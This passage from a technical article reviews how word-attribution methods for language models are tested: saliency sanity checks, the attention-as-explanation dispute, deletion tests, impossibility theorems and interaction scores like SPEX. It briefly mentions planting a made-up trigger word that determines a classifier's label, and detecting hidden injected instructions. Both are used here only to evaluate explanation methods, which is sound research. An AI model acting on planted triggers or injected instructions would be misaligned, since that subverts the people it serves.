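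A test would be especially useful because Steerling's scores aren't computed directly from the paper's definition. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as a leave-one-out score with a mask as the baseline, but compute it with integrated gradients. They say the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the word, but this seems true only of the two ends, because training masks whole tokens.

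The standard method moves all the words along the path together, so its scores can differ from leave-one-out scores, as they did for "not bad". Moving only one word gives the leave-one-out score, apart from rounding, but two runs of the model would give that score directly. Masking one word at a time would make better use of Steerling's training.

### Where the guarantee stops

Madsen and colleagues promise to answer specified questions, not to explain every neuron or attention head. The concept layer comes after all the transformer layers, so it might show that a Texas concept contributed to "Austin", but finding out how the model got from "Dallas" to Texas would still require tracing the computation through those layers.

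A concept's contribution to the logit can also be correct while its label is incomplete. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so a reader would misunderstand what contributed. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable when the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The concepts feed directly into the logits, which largely answers that objection. The accuracy of the labels is more open to doubt. A language model rated how well they matched the words each concept promotes, and the average score was 3.8 out of 5. The measured overlap between known and discovered concepts also rose from 1.5 to 2.9 after instruction training.

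Even a correct attribution can be hard to use if the concepts have vague labels. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling's concept scores to study why examples in the prompt made the model more overconfident. The example question was about a headache and tiredness, but the largest changes were in concepts for procedures and generic reasoning, not medical ones. This may be a real finding about overconfidence, but such broad concepts give a developer little idea of what to fix.

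Most of the evidence about Steerling comes from its developer, Guide Labs. In an outside test, Basu and colleagues gave the model descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care, and changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of emergency. Their best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing randomly chosen concepts worked about as well. The test measured steering rather than attribution, and Guide Labs uses a different steering method, which adds a concept's direction in earlier layers. Still, knowing exactly how a concept affects one logit did not give Basu and colleagues a way to correct whole answers.

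The approach also doesn't help with most deployed models. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that these are autoregressive and that nobody can add Steerling's guarantees to them after training. However, developers might be able to get a familiar baseline without switching to diffusion. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggested training an autoregressive model to predict the next token with random words in its input masked, but they left this for future work.

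## Whether word scores describe the model they are computed from

Word scores describe a model only if they would be different for a model that had learned something else. A program with a list of emotional words could highlight "engrossing" and "never boring" in a film review without running the model, and almost any reader would think it had found the right words. Researchers have several ways to check whether scores depend on what the model has learned.

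### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests for methods that score the pixels of an image, instead of words, and display the scores as a map. In the random-weights test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map for the same image at each stage. In the shuffled-labels test, they trained a new network on randomly labelled images until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

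They used a large photo classifier, Inception v3, and small networks that classified handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM scores regions of an image using gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner-looking pictures. Its map of a bird hardly changed when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from GradCAM and guided backpropagation, also failed.

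The failed maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may take it as evidence that the classifier used the bird, even though the outline comes from the photo.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird was still visible in the maps after several stages of randomisation. The maps from before and after randomisation remained similar if their plus and minus signs were ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

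This happens because both methods multiply by the input. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). A black pixel, with x = 0, scores 0 whatever the weights are, and a bright pixel usually doesn't, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image. Integrated gradients satisfy all six of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms, but none of the axioms prevents this.

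Passing both tests is weak evidence for a method, because a method that used the model's weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass them.

### Two replies from 2021

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result of comparing a trained network's map with a random network's can depend on the training task. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network's map might too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps can therefore match even if the method works properly.

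In causal terms, the task influences both the trained model and the images used to test it, so it is a confounder. Let S(x; M) be the map for image x and model M, let Mₜ be a model trained on task t, and let M′ be a random one. The effect of training on the map is then

Λ(x) = Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] × P(t | x),

which averages over the tasks that the image could have come from. Adebayo and colleagues had compared the maps on only one ordinary task for each set of images.

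Yona and Greenfeld therefore invented tasks in which a trained network has to attend to something that a random one would not single out. In one, they cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether an image had been cut. In another, they put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photo that came from a fixed group of five classes. After training, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso. Maps for networks without this training covered both photos.

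These results show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, so rejecting it outright went too far. But they consist of example maps for two methods, judged by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues had found that kind of judgement misleading. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they think the randomisation tests are too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

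Whether integrated gradients passes the random-weights test can also depend on how researchers measure similarity between maps. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with and without the method's final multiplication by the input. On a measure of visible structure, maps made without the multiplication kept only about half as much similarity to the originals as maps made with it. On rank correlation, both versions fell to about zero once the last layer was random.

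They also ran the test on text, using a BERT model trained to classify sentences from film reviews. Both versions passed, with a median similarity close to zero between the scores before and after randomisation. The result differs from that for images because text has no equivalent of the black pixel, which always scores 0. A word's score is the sum of the many numbers in its embedding, each multiplied by its gradient. For example, a word with the embedding (1, −2, 2) scores 0 if the gradients are (2, 1, 0) and 4 if they are (0, −1, 1).

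The best-known failure of integrated gradients on images therefore doesn't seem to carry over to text, although Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested only one language model and averaged their measures over just ten sentences. Leave-one-out scores are unlikely to fail this way, because they are computed by rerunning the model being explained. But a score that changes with the model can still point to the wrong word.

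### The attention dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) questioned whether a high attention weight means that a word was responsible for the model's answer, even though the model itself computes these weights while producing the answer. They mostly studied an older design, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions and compute a list of numbers hₜ for each word. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight αₜ, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ.

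If attention weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients and leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. On sentences from film reviews, the average τ was about 0.39 for gradients and 0.34 for leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, the averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed more closely with each other than either did with attention.

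For a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification tasks. This suggests that the weak correlations come from the recurrent layers. By the time a recurrent network applies attention, its list of numbers for one word also contains information about the others, so a high weight on "was" may mean that the network is using information from "waste".

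Different weights should also lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and found that the prediction often barely moved. Then they searched for the most different weights α̃ that left it almost unchanged:

maximise JSD(α̃, α), subject to TVD(ỹ, y) ≤ ε.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of weights are, up to a maximum of about 0.69. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the total change in the predicted probabilities, and its limit, ε, was 0.01 for classification. In a review that ended by calling the film a waste of time, the network attended to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these records strongly indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention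 away from them did change the prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be right without being the only one. In question answering, for example, the alternative weights often moved attention to another copy of the right word. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces a case in which John and Sandra both travelled to the garden, so either occurrence of "garden" gives the answer.

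"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of its own. One gave every word the same attention weight, to see whether the network needed attention at all. On a dataset of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 (out of 1). Because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", the paper left this dataset and a second news dataset out of its other tests.

Another test measured how much attention varies between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Attention varied little on film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes. The alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients were therefore less remarkable than they had seemed.

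For the remaining two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. Its training minimised

TVD(yₐ, y) − λ × KL(αₐ ‖ α),

where yₐ and αₐ are the adversary's predictions and attention weights, KL is another measure of how different the weights are, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The adversaries predicted about as accurately as the original networks, with average JSDs between 0.41 and 0.51. Very different attention patterns can therefore come from a properly trained network, although they were less extreme than the ones chosen text by text.

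Finally, they checked whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple classifier that looked at each word separately and combined the results using a fixed set of weights. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
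| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights were the best guide on three datasets and almost the best on the fourth. The adversary's weights did badly except on anaemia, where they were closer to the original's.

The weak correlations still held, as did the finding that a model can reach the same prediction with different attention. But learned attention was not arbitrary, since the original weights contained information about the words that a different classifier could use. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried and failed to produce adversarial attention for question answering and inference tasks. Alternatives may therefore be easy to find partly because yes-or-no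 classification requires a network to reduce a whole text to one number.

The weak correlations are also hard to interpret. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores aren't ground truth either, so when they disagree with attention, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. A current language model also has many attention heads in each of many layers, so it has no single attention weight for a word. AT2, described earlier, handles this by learning how much weight to give each head.

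### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Most tests on current language models check the scores against the effects of removing words. A deletion test removes words from the highest-scoring down and measures how quickly the answer changes. An insertion test starts from a blank text and adds words back in the same order. If c(i) measures how close the output is to the original when only the top i of d words are visible, the result of an insertion test is the average

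(1/d) Σᵢ c(i),

known as the area under the curve. Two related measures look at a chosen set of top words. Comprehensiveness is how far the output moves when those words are missing, and sufficiency is how well it holds up when they are all that is left. SelfCite's two checks on a citation have the same form.

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores, so they can miss important differences in size. For "not bad", the leave-one-out scores of (3, 2) and the Shapley values of (1, 0) both rank "not" first, so the two methods get identical results on these tests.

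The tests also require a single ranking to pick out the best set of words to keep at every size, which may be impossible. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that the ranking with the best insertion curve does this only if each best set contains the next smaller one. This condition can easily fail for text. In "fine, not bad", the best single word to keep might be "fine" while the best pair is "not bad".

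These tests also favour methods that resemble them. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce maps that maximise the area under the curve, and report that it beats other methods on images. This is reasonable if one accepts the curve as the definition of a good explanation, but a high score is then no longer independent evidence that the maps are good explanations.

The most serious problem is that a text with many words missing is unlike the texts most models were trained on, so the answer may change only because the text is garbled. Masked training is meant to reduce this problem.

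*ReAGent*'s developers, Zhao and Shan, tried to avoid the problem in 2024 with "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Instead of removing a fixed set of top words, their sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, and their comprehensiveness test removes it with that probability. If d is the distance between the model's output probabilities for the full text and for a changed text, the two measures are

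sufficiency = max(0, d(blank) − d(kept)) / d(blank),

comprehensiveness = d(removed) / d(blank).

The word "soft" is somewhat misleading, because each trial either leaves a word's embedding intact or sets it to zero, so the model still receives text with missing words.

### Better scores from keeping more words

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies another fault in these soft measures. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, and the model does better with more text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Before any correction, random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and integrated gradients got 0.089.

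To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share π of the m words on average:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π.

For example, suppose two words have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. Squaring the scores gives 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.5, so both words become less likely to stay but their order does not change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

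With the correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on the film reviews, for both Llama-3.1-8B and a second model, Mistral-7B. Averaged across five datasets, every real method also beat random scores for sufficiency, though none was clearly the best. On the one dataset where Huang and Chan discuss the whole curve, most methods had an advantage only when about half to two-thirds of the words remained. They don't know whether this is because the model needs the surrounding words or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

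Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, combines gradients with a modified form of attention and had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. There are reasons to doubt this result. The researchers tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM used for the best score on each dataset and model, but ran most competing methods with default settings. They also ran integrated gradients with 16 points along the path, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary.

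BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, also has a large effect on the averages. One of the two models had comprehensiveness values of about 1.6 to 2.4 on it. A value above 1 means that deleting some of the words changed the output more than blanking every word. The importance of the deleted words can hardly explain this, which suggests that the model was reacting to damaged text. Grad-ELLM has the highest average for that model over all five datasets, at 0.919. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.550, behind 0.567 for attention and 0.568 for Value Zeroing, which sets one token's internal representation to zero at a time and measures the effect.

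On the other model, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness on film-review sentences. Their average over the five datasets was 0.499, against 0.520 for Grad-ELLM. The correction removes one unfair advantage, but random scores do so well on the comprehensiveness test that it provides little evidence about which method is faithful.

Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test in which the model kept the attention weights it had computed for the intact text. In that version, several methods consistently beat raw attention. A word can affect an answer directly or by redirecting attention to other words, and only the ordinary test measures both effects. As with attribution graphs, freezing attention changes which words seem to matter.

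### Planting the answer

A researcher can check the scores without deleting anything by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. In Yona and Greenfeld's pair of photos, the espresso determined the label, so a good map had to highlight it. Bastings and colleagues adapted the idea to text classifiers in 2021. The researcher can add a made-up word to the training examples, let it determine the label, confirm that the trained model follows it, and count how often a method ranks it first. Because the word means nothing to a reader, a method can't succeed just by highlighting words that look important.

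A test that plants a word must confirm that the model follows it. In the Tupper Lake example, a method that gave the inserted string the top score would have seemed correct but been wrong. ContextCite's success at finding hidden instructions is better evidence for removal scores, because that test counted only successful attacks. However, a whole inserted instruction is easier to find than one word.

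Planted causes can also interact. Suppose either of two made-up words is enough to trigger an answer, and a text contains both. Removing one word doesn't change the answer, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, while Shapley values give each half the credit. If the answer requires both words, leave-one-out gives each full credit, and Shapley values again give each half. A test with only one planted word would not reveal these differences.

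### Which methods do best

Huang and Chan ran the widest comparison here on language models, and the winner changed with the test and the model. For deletion and insertion, they removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time and measured how often the model's answer differed from its original one. These are the averages over the datasets:

| Test | Model | Best method | Runner-up | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
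| Deletion (higher is better) | Llama 8B | Value Zeroing, 0.286 | Grad-ELLM, 0.284 | 0.231 |
| Deletion (higher is better) | Mistral 7B | Attention, 0.302 | Value Zeroing, 0.283 | 0.238 |
| Insertion (lower is better) | Llama 8B | DeepLIFT, 0.142 | Gradient × input, 0.144 | 0.213 |
| Insertion (lower is better) | Mistral 7B | Gradient, 0.140 | DeepLIFT, 0.142 | 0.224 |
| Corrected sufficiency (higher is better) | Llama 70B | Attention, 0.619 | Gradient, 0.603 | 0.510 |
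| Corrected comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Llama 70B | Grad-ELLM, 0.420 | Attention, 0.416 | 0.377 |

Raw attention from the last layer does surprisingly well for a method that has been said to explain nothing. It is also fast, taking 0.3 seconds per film review on the 8B model, compared with 45 seconds for Value Zeroing. Integrated gradients, the method with the strongest mathematical justification, never ranks first or second in this table and scored below random on the last test. The small number of path points used may partly explain these results.

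A better test would combine planting with randomisation. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a language model on the same texts, each containing the same made-up word, so that the word determines the answer in one copy and is unrelated to it in the other. They would then swap the word for ordinary ones to confirm that only the first copy's answers depend on it. A method that describes the model should give the word a high score for the first copy and a score near zero for the second when both are given the same text. Neither the text's appearance nor a reader's sense of what matters could explain that difference.

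For rules that involve two words, researchers would have to decide beforehand whether the scores should predict the effects of deleting words or divide the credit between the two words.

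## What a word score implies about other inputs

Someone who sees the scores will probably expect the answer to change if they delete a word with a high score, and to stay the same if they delete one with a score near zero. Both expectations can be wrong even if the method has worked as intended.

Two hypothetical models look for the words "refund" and "urgent" in a customer's email. One outputs 1 (yes) only if both words are present, and the other outputs 1 if either is. Otherwise, each outputs 0 (no). Both models therefore output 1 for an email that contains both words and 0 for a baseline that contains neither.

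In the model that needs both words, the output changes when the second word is added. In the model that needs either word, it changes when the first is added. Each word comes first in half of the possible orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both models. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. If a and b measure how far each word is present, as in the "not bad" example, the two models are ab and a + b − ab. When a and b both equal t, the gradient for a is t in the first model and 1 − t in the second, and both average 1/2 as t goes from 0 to 1.

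But deleting "urgent" changes the answer from yes to no in the model that needs both words and has no effect in the model that needs either one. Leave-one-out scores show this difference but miss others. The model that needs either word gets (0, 0), although deleting both words would change its answer. A model that always answers yes gets the same scores. The model that needs both words gets (1, 1), and so does a model that answers yes when the email has both words or neither.

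| The model answers yes | Shapley values and integrated gradients | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| only if both words are present | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| if either word is present | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |
| always | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| if both words are present or both are absent | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

In each column, two pairs of models have matching entries, but no two models match in both columns, so the columns together distinguish all four. This doesn't work for longer texts, where there are far more possible combinations of words than scores.

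Real models show both patterns, at least for whole inputs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models that accept text and images, giving them two inputs together and then each alone. When the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, neither input alone reproduced the answer in 38% of cases. This may overstate how often they needed both, because the whole set of genres had to match. When the inputs were a text version and a picture of the same maths problem, either alone was enough in 81% of cases on one task and 55% on another. The models' own accounts were a poor guide, implying that they needed both inputs for only 14% of the films.

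### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that satisfy two conditions. The first is completeness, using the average output over the baseline if the baseline consists of several inputs. The second is a form of linearity. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP satisfy both conditions.

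They treat reading a score as a hypothesis test. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether an applicant will get a loan, and the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. The null hypothesis is that the output rises with income near the applicant's actual income, and the alternative is that it falls. The applicant sees only the scores and follows some rule h, which gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. If F₀ is the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true and F₁ the set for which the alternative is true, the quality of the rule depends on its worst cases:

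specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(scores of f) for any f in F₀,

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(scores of f) for any f in F₁.

A perfect rule would have a value of 1 for both. The theorem is that every rule has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1. So no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. The same bound applies to determining whether the output depends on an input at all.

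The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways near the actual input but receive the same score. Each model has a single input, whose actual value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. By completeness, the score must be f(1) − f(0). Between 0.8 and 1.2, the first model follows f(x) = x, so it rises, and the second follows f(x) = 2 − x, so it falls. Both models have f(0) = 1, and a straight line connects that point to the value at 0.8. Both also have f(1) = 1, so both scores are 0. Changing f(0) in both models could give them any other shared score without affecting what they do near 1. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many inputs, because the other inputs can contribute separate terms that leave this score unchanged.

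These models consist of a few straight pieces, so ordinary neural networks can reproduce them exactly. The problem arises because a complete score must reflect the model's behavior at the baseline, which may be far from the inputs the reader is asking about.

Gradients don't have this problem, since they are +1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, a rule based on the gradient can perfectly separate models whose output barely moves from models whose output clearly moves. Complete and linear methods can't guarantee this, however small the change. But how small the change must be depends on the model, and replacing one word with another rarely changes an embedding only slightly.

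### Beyond the worst case

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study a family of simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, a complete and linear score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if a = 1, n = 2, and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the score is f(1) minus the average output, or 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, although the slope at 1 is +1.

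They also trained ten neural networks, differing only in their random seeds, on each of eight datasets, five of tables, such as credit applications, and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they used the scores to predict whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering the input would, and whether changing the input would affect the output unusually strongly. They checked these predictions by moving the input up and down by as much as 10% of its range.

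SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. These results are good evidence that the failure isn't limited to specially constructed models. Still, local methods should do well on questions about small changes, and each input in the image tests was a single pixel, which may matter very little. The datasets also contained no text.

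### Asking the model directly

If the question is how the output responds to certain changes, one can make those changes and look. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many attempts this takes. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the output ever moves by at least ε when one input varies over a range δ, and suppose the output can't change faster than some rate L. They pick n values at random, run the model on each, and conclude that the input matters if any run changes the output enough. This rule never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1, and its sensitivity is

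1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the part in brackets is 0.6, so five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. Reaching a similar standard for ten inputs varying together takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Repeated queries are reliable, but they can take a lot of computation and work only for a question stated in advance.

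For text, the question is often narrow enough to test with little computation. Deleting "urgent" and running the model again shows whether the answer requires both words or whether either one is enough. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the reader has to compare how often each answer appears with and without the word, as in the experiments with edited prompts.

### What the theorem covers for words

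The theorem assumes that an input can vary continuously and that the class of models is flexible enough to include those used in the proof. It doesn't apply to simple additive models, for which the scores can be exactly right. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for inputs with a limited number of values, as long as there are more than a few values, but they don't write it out.

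The theorem doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent, because such a word has only two values. The proof requires that the function can curve between the baseline and the values the reader asks about, but when the reader asks what happens if the word is removed, the baseline is the value in question. If a model adds up a separate effect for each word, completeness and linearity require each score to equal the effect of deleting that word.

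Language models don't simply add up the effects of words, but the same bound can also be derived from the two models of customer emails. Let the null hypothesis be that deleting "urgent" doesn't change the answer, which is true of the model that needs either word and false of the model that needs both. The two models have identical Shapley values, so any rule for interpreting these values rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, h, in both cases. The rule's specificity is then at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h, which is no better than guessing. Any complete method that gives equal scores to interchangeable words has this weakness.

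Bilodeau and colleagues use a study of clinical trials as motivation. The study computed Shapley values for the criteria that decide which patients can take part, and concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measured result. A trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, so the criteria resemble words more than continuous inputs. But the conclusion still doesn't follow. In the last row of the table, both words have a Shapley value of zero, yet removing either one changes the answer.

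The theorem probably matters more for replacing a word than for deleting one, because a token can take tens of thousands of values. A score for "Dallas" measured against a blank depends on what the model does with "Dallas" and with the blank, so it may carry no information about what the model would do with "Oakland".

### When methods disagree

People who use several methods on the same prediction often get conflicting scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often encountered disagreement between methods.

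The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. Their text model was a recurrent network that sorted sentences from news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. Agreement can be this low even when two methods choose the same words. If they put the same 11 words in random order, only one word in 11, or 9%, would match on average. The share of words that appear in both lists, whatever their rank, is more informative. The gradient and gradient × input, one of the closer pairs, shared 61% of their top 11 words. The sentences averaged about 44 words, so two random lists of 11 would share about 25%.

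Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

As with "not bad", the methods may be measuring different things. One of the data scientists described two explanations of a refused loan, one with a positive score for bankruptcy and one with a negative score, and called this a clear disagreement. But for the function x² − x at x = 1, the gradient is +1 and the Shapley value with the baseline above is −0.75, and both are correct. A slightly larger x would raise the output, but the output is still below its average at the baseline. The practitioner needs to decide whether they want to know about a small change or about the comparison with the baseline.

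*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. If this pushes a model towards adding up the effects of its inputs, its scores should become better guides to other inputs. But agreement alone doesn't guarantee this. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly on both models of customer emails, and a reader still can't infer from them what a deletion would do.

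### Correlated inputs

A score may also give little information about another version of the same model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the model, a stable one stays the same after retraining with a different random seed, and a complete one ranks every pair of inputs. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether scores add up.

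If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another run may produce one that relies mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse between them, so it can't also be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to declare a tie. In the paper's example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times, and income and debt-to-income ratio each come out as the most important input in about half of the runs. The paper recommends averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the averages don't differ clearly.

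The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. It wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity can't coexist; SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. A computer has checked 305 of its theorems and lemmas, but that confirms only that they follow from the assumptions. Caraker and colleagues also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings measure each input's overall importance across a dataset, whereas a word score concerns one answer from one model.

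The central argument still seems sound, and it doesn't depend on SHAP. A word's score may differ between two models and be right for both, so the argument isn't really an objection to word scores. If "waste" and "boring" usually appear in the same reviews, two models trained on those reviews could give the same answer for almost all of them while relying on different words. Someone who uses one model's scores to edit a prompt for its successor could therefore be misled.

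### Scores for groups of words

The models of customer emails are easy to tell apart with a score for the pair of words:

f(both words) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

This gives 1 for the model that needs both words and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the model that needs either one. A positive value means the words' joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means their effects partly overlap.

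Longer texts are difficult because they contain so many groups of words. A passage of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five, and methods that examine every possible group stop being practical at about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can handle about 1,000. The paper illustrates the need for it with a review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies the combination.

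SPEX writes the output as a sum with one coefficient, F(T), for every possible group of words T. If S is the set of words left visible, then

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T),

so each coefficient counts as positive when an even number of the group's words are visible and negative when an odd number are. For both models of customer emails, the coefficient for each single word is −1/4. The coefficient for the pair is +1/4 in the model that needs both words and −1/4 in the model that needs either. A formula listed by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, shows why Shapley values miss the difference:

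φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T) / |T|,

where the sum includes only groups that contain word i and have an odd number of words. It therefore leaves out the pair, and the result is −2 × (−1/4) = 1/2 in both models.

SPEX assumes that most coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones involve few words, usually no more than five. It hides words in chosen patterns, and each set of patterns gives the totals of many bundles of coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many bundles contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the patterns, which either reverses a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in its group. The sequence of reversals identifies the group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message sent over a noisy phone line.

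SPEX takes about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs would take about 30,000 runs if the same settings still worked. SPEX can fail if the output depends on many interactions.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages. They hid new random sets of words or sentences and measured how well the coefficients predicted the model's output. On long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% more accurate than single-word scores. On short inputs, methods that examine every group could do about as well as SPEX.

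Another test of SPEX used HotpotQA questions whose answers require facts from several sentences. SPEX recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. In a passage of 128 sentences, its strongest group of three consisted of the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human markings don't record how the sentences combine, so they can't confirm that an interaction is right. The markings also show what a person would need, and the model may have used something else.

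ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs by exploiting a pattern found in two tasks, one with film reviews and one with image captions. When a group of words had a large coefficient, the groups formed by dropping one of its words did too more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, fits a collection of decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the coefficients from the trees. Across four datasets, it predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a weighted sum of single-input scores, the kind of fit that ContextCite uses. The weighted sum stopped improving as the number of runs grew because it cannot represent interactions.

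The method is less reliable when a combination matters but its parts don't. For example, the model that answers yes when the input contains both words or neither has a coefficient of 1/2 for the pair but 0 for each single word. Decision trees grow by finding one useful input at a time, so they could easily miss such a pair in a long text. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on functions of this kind.

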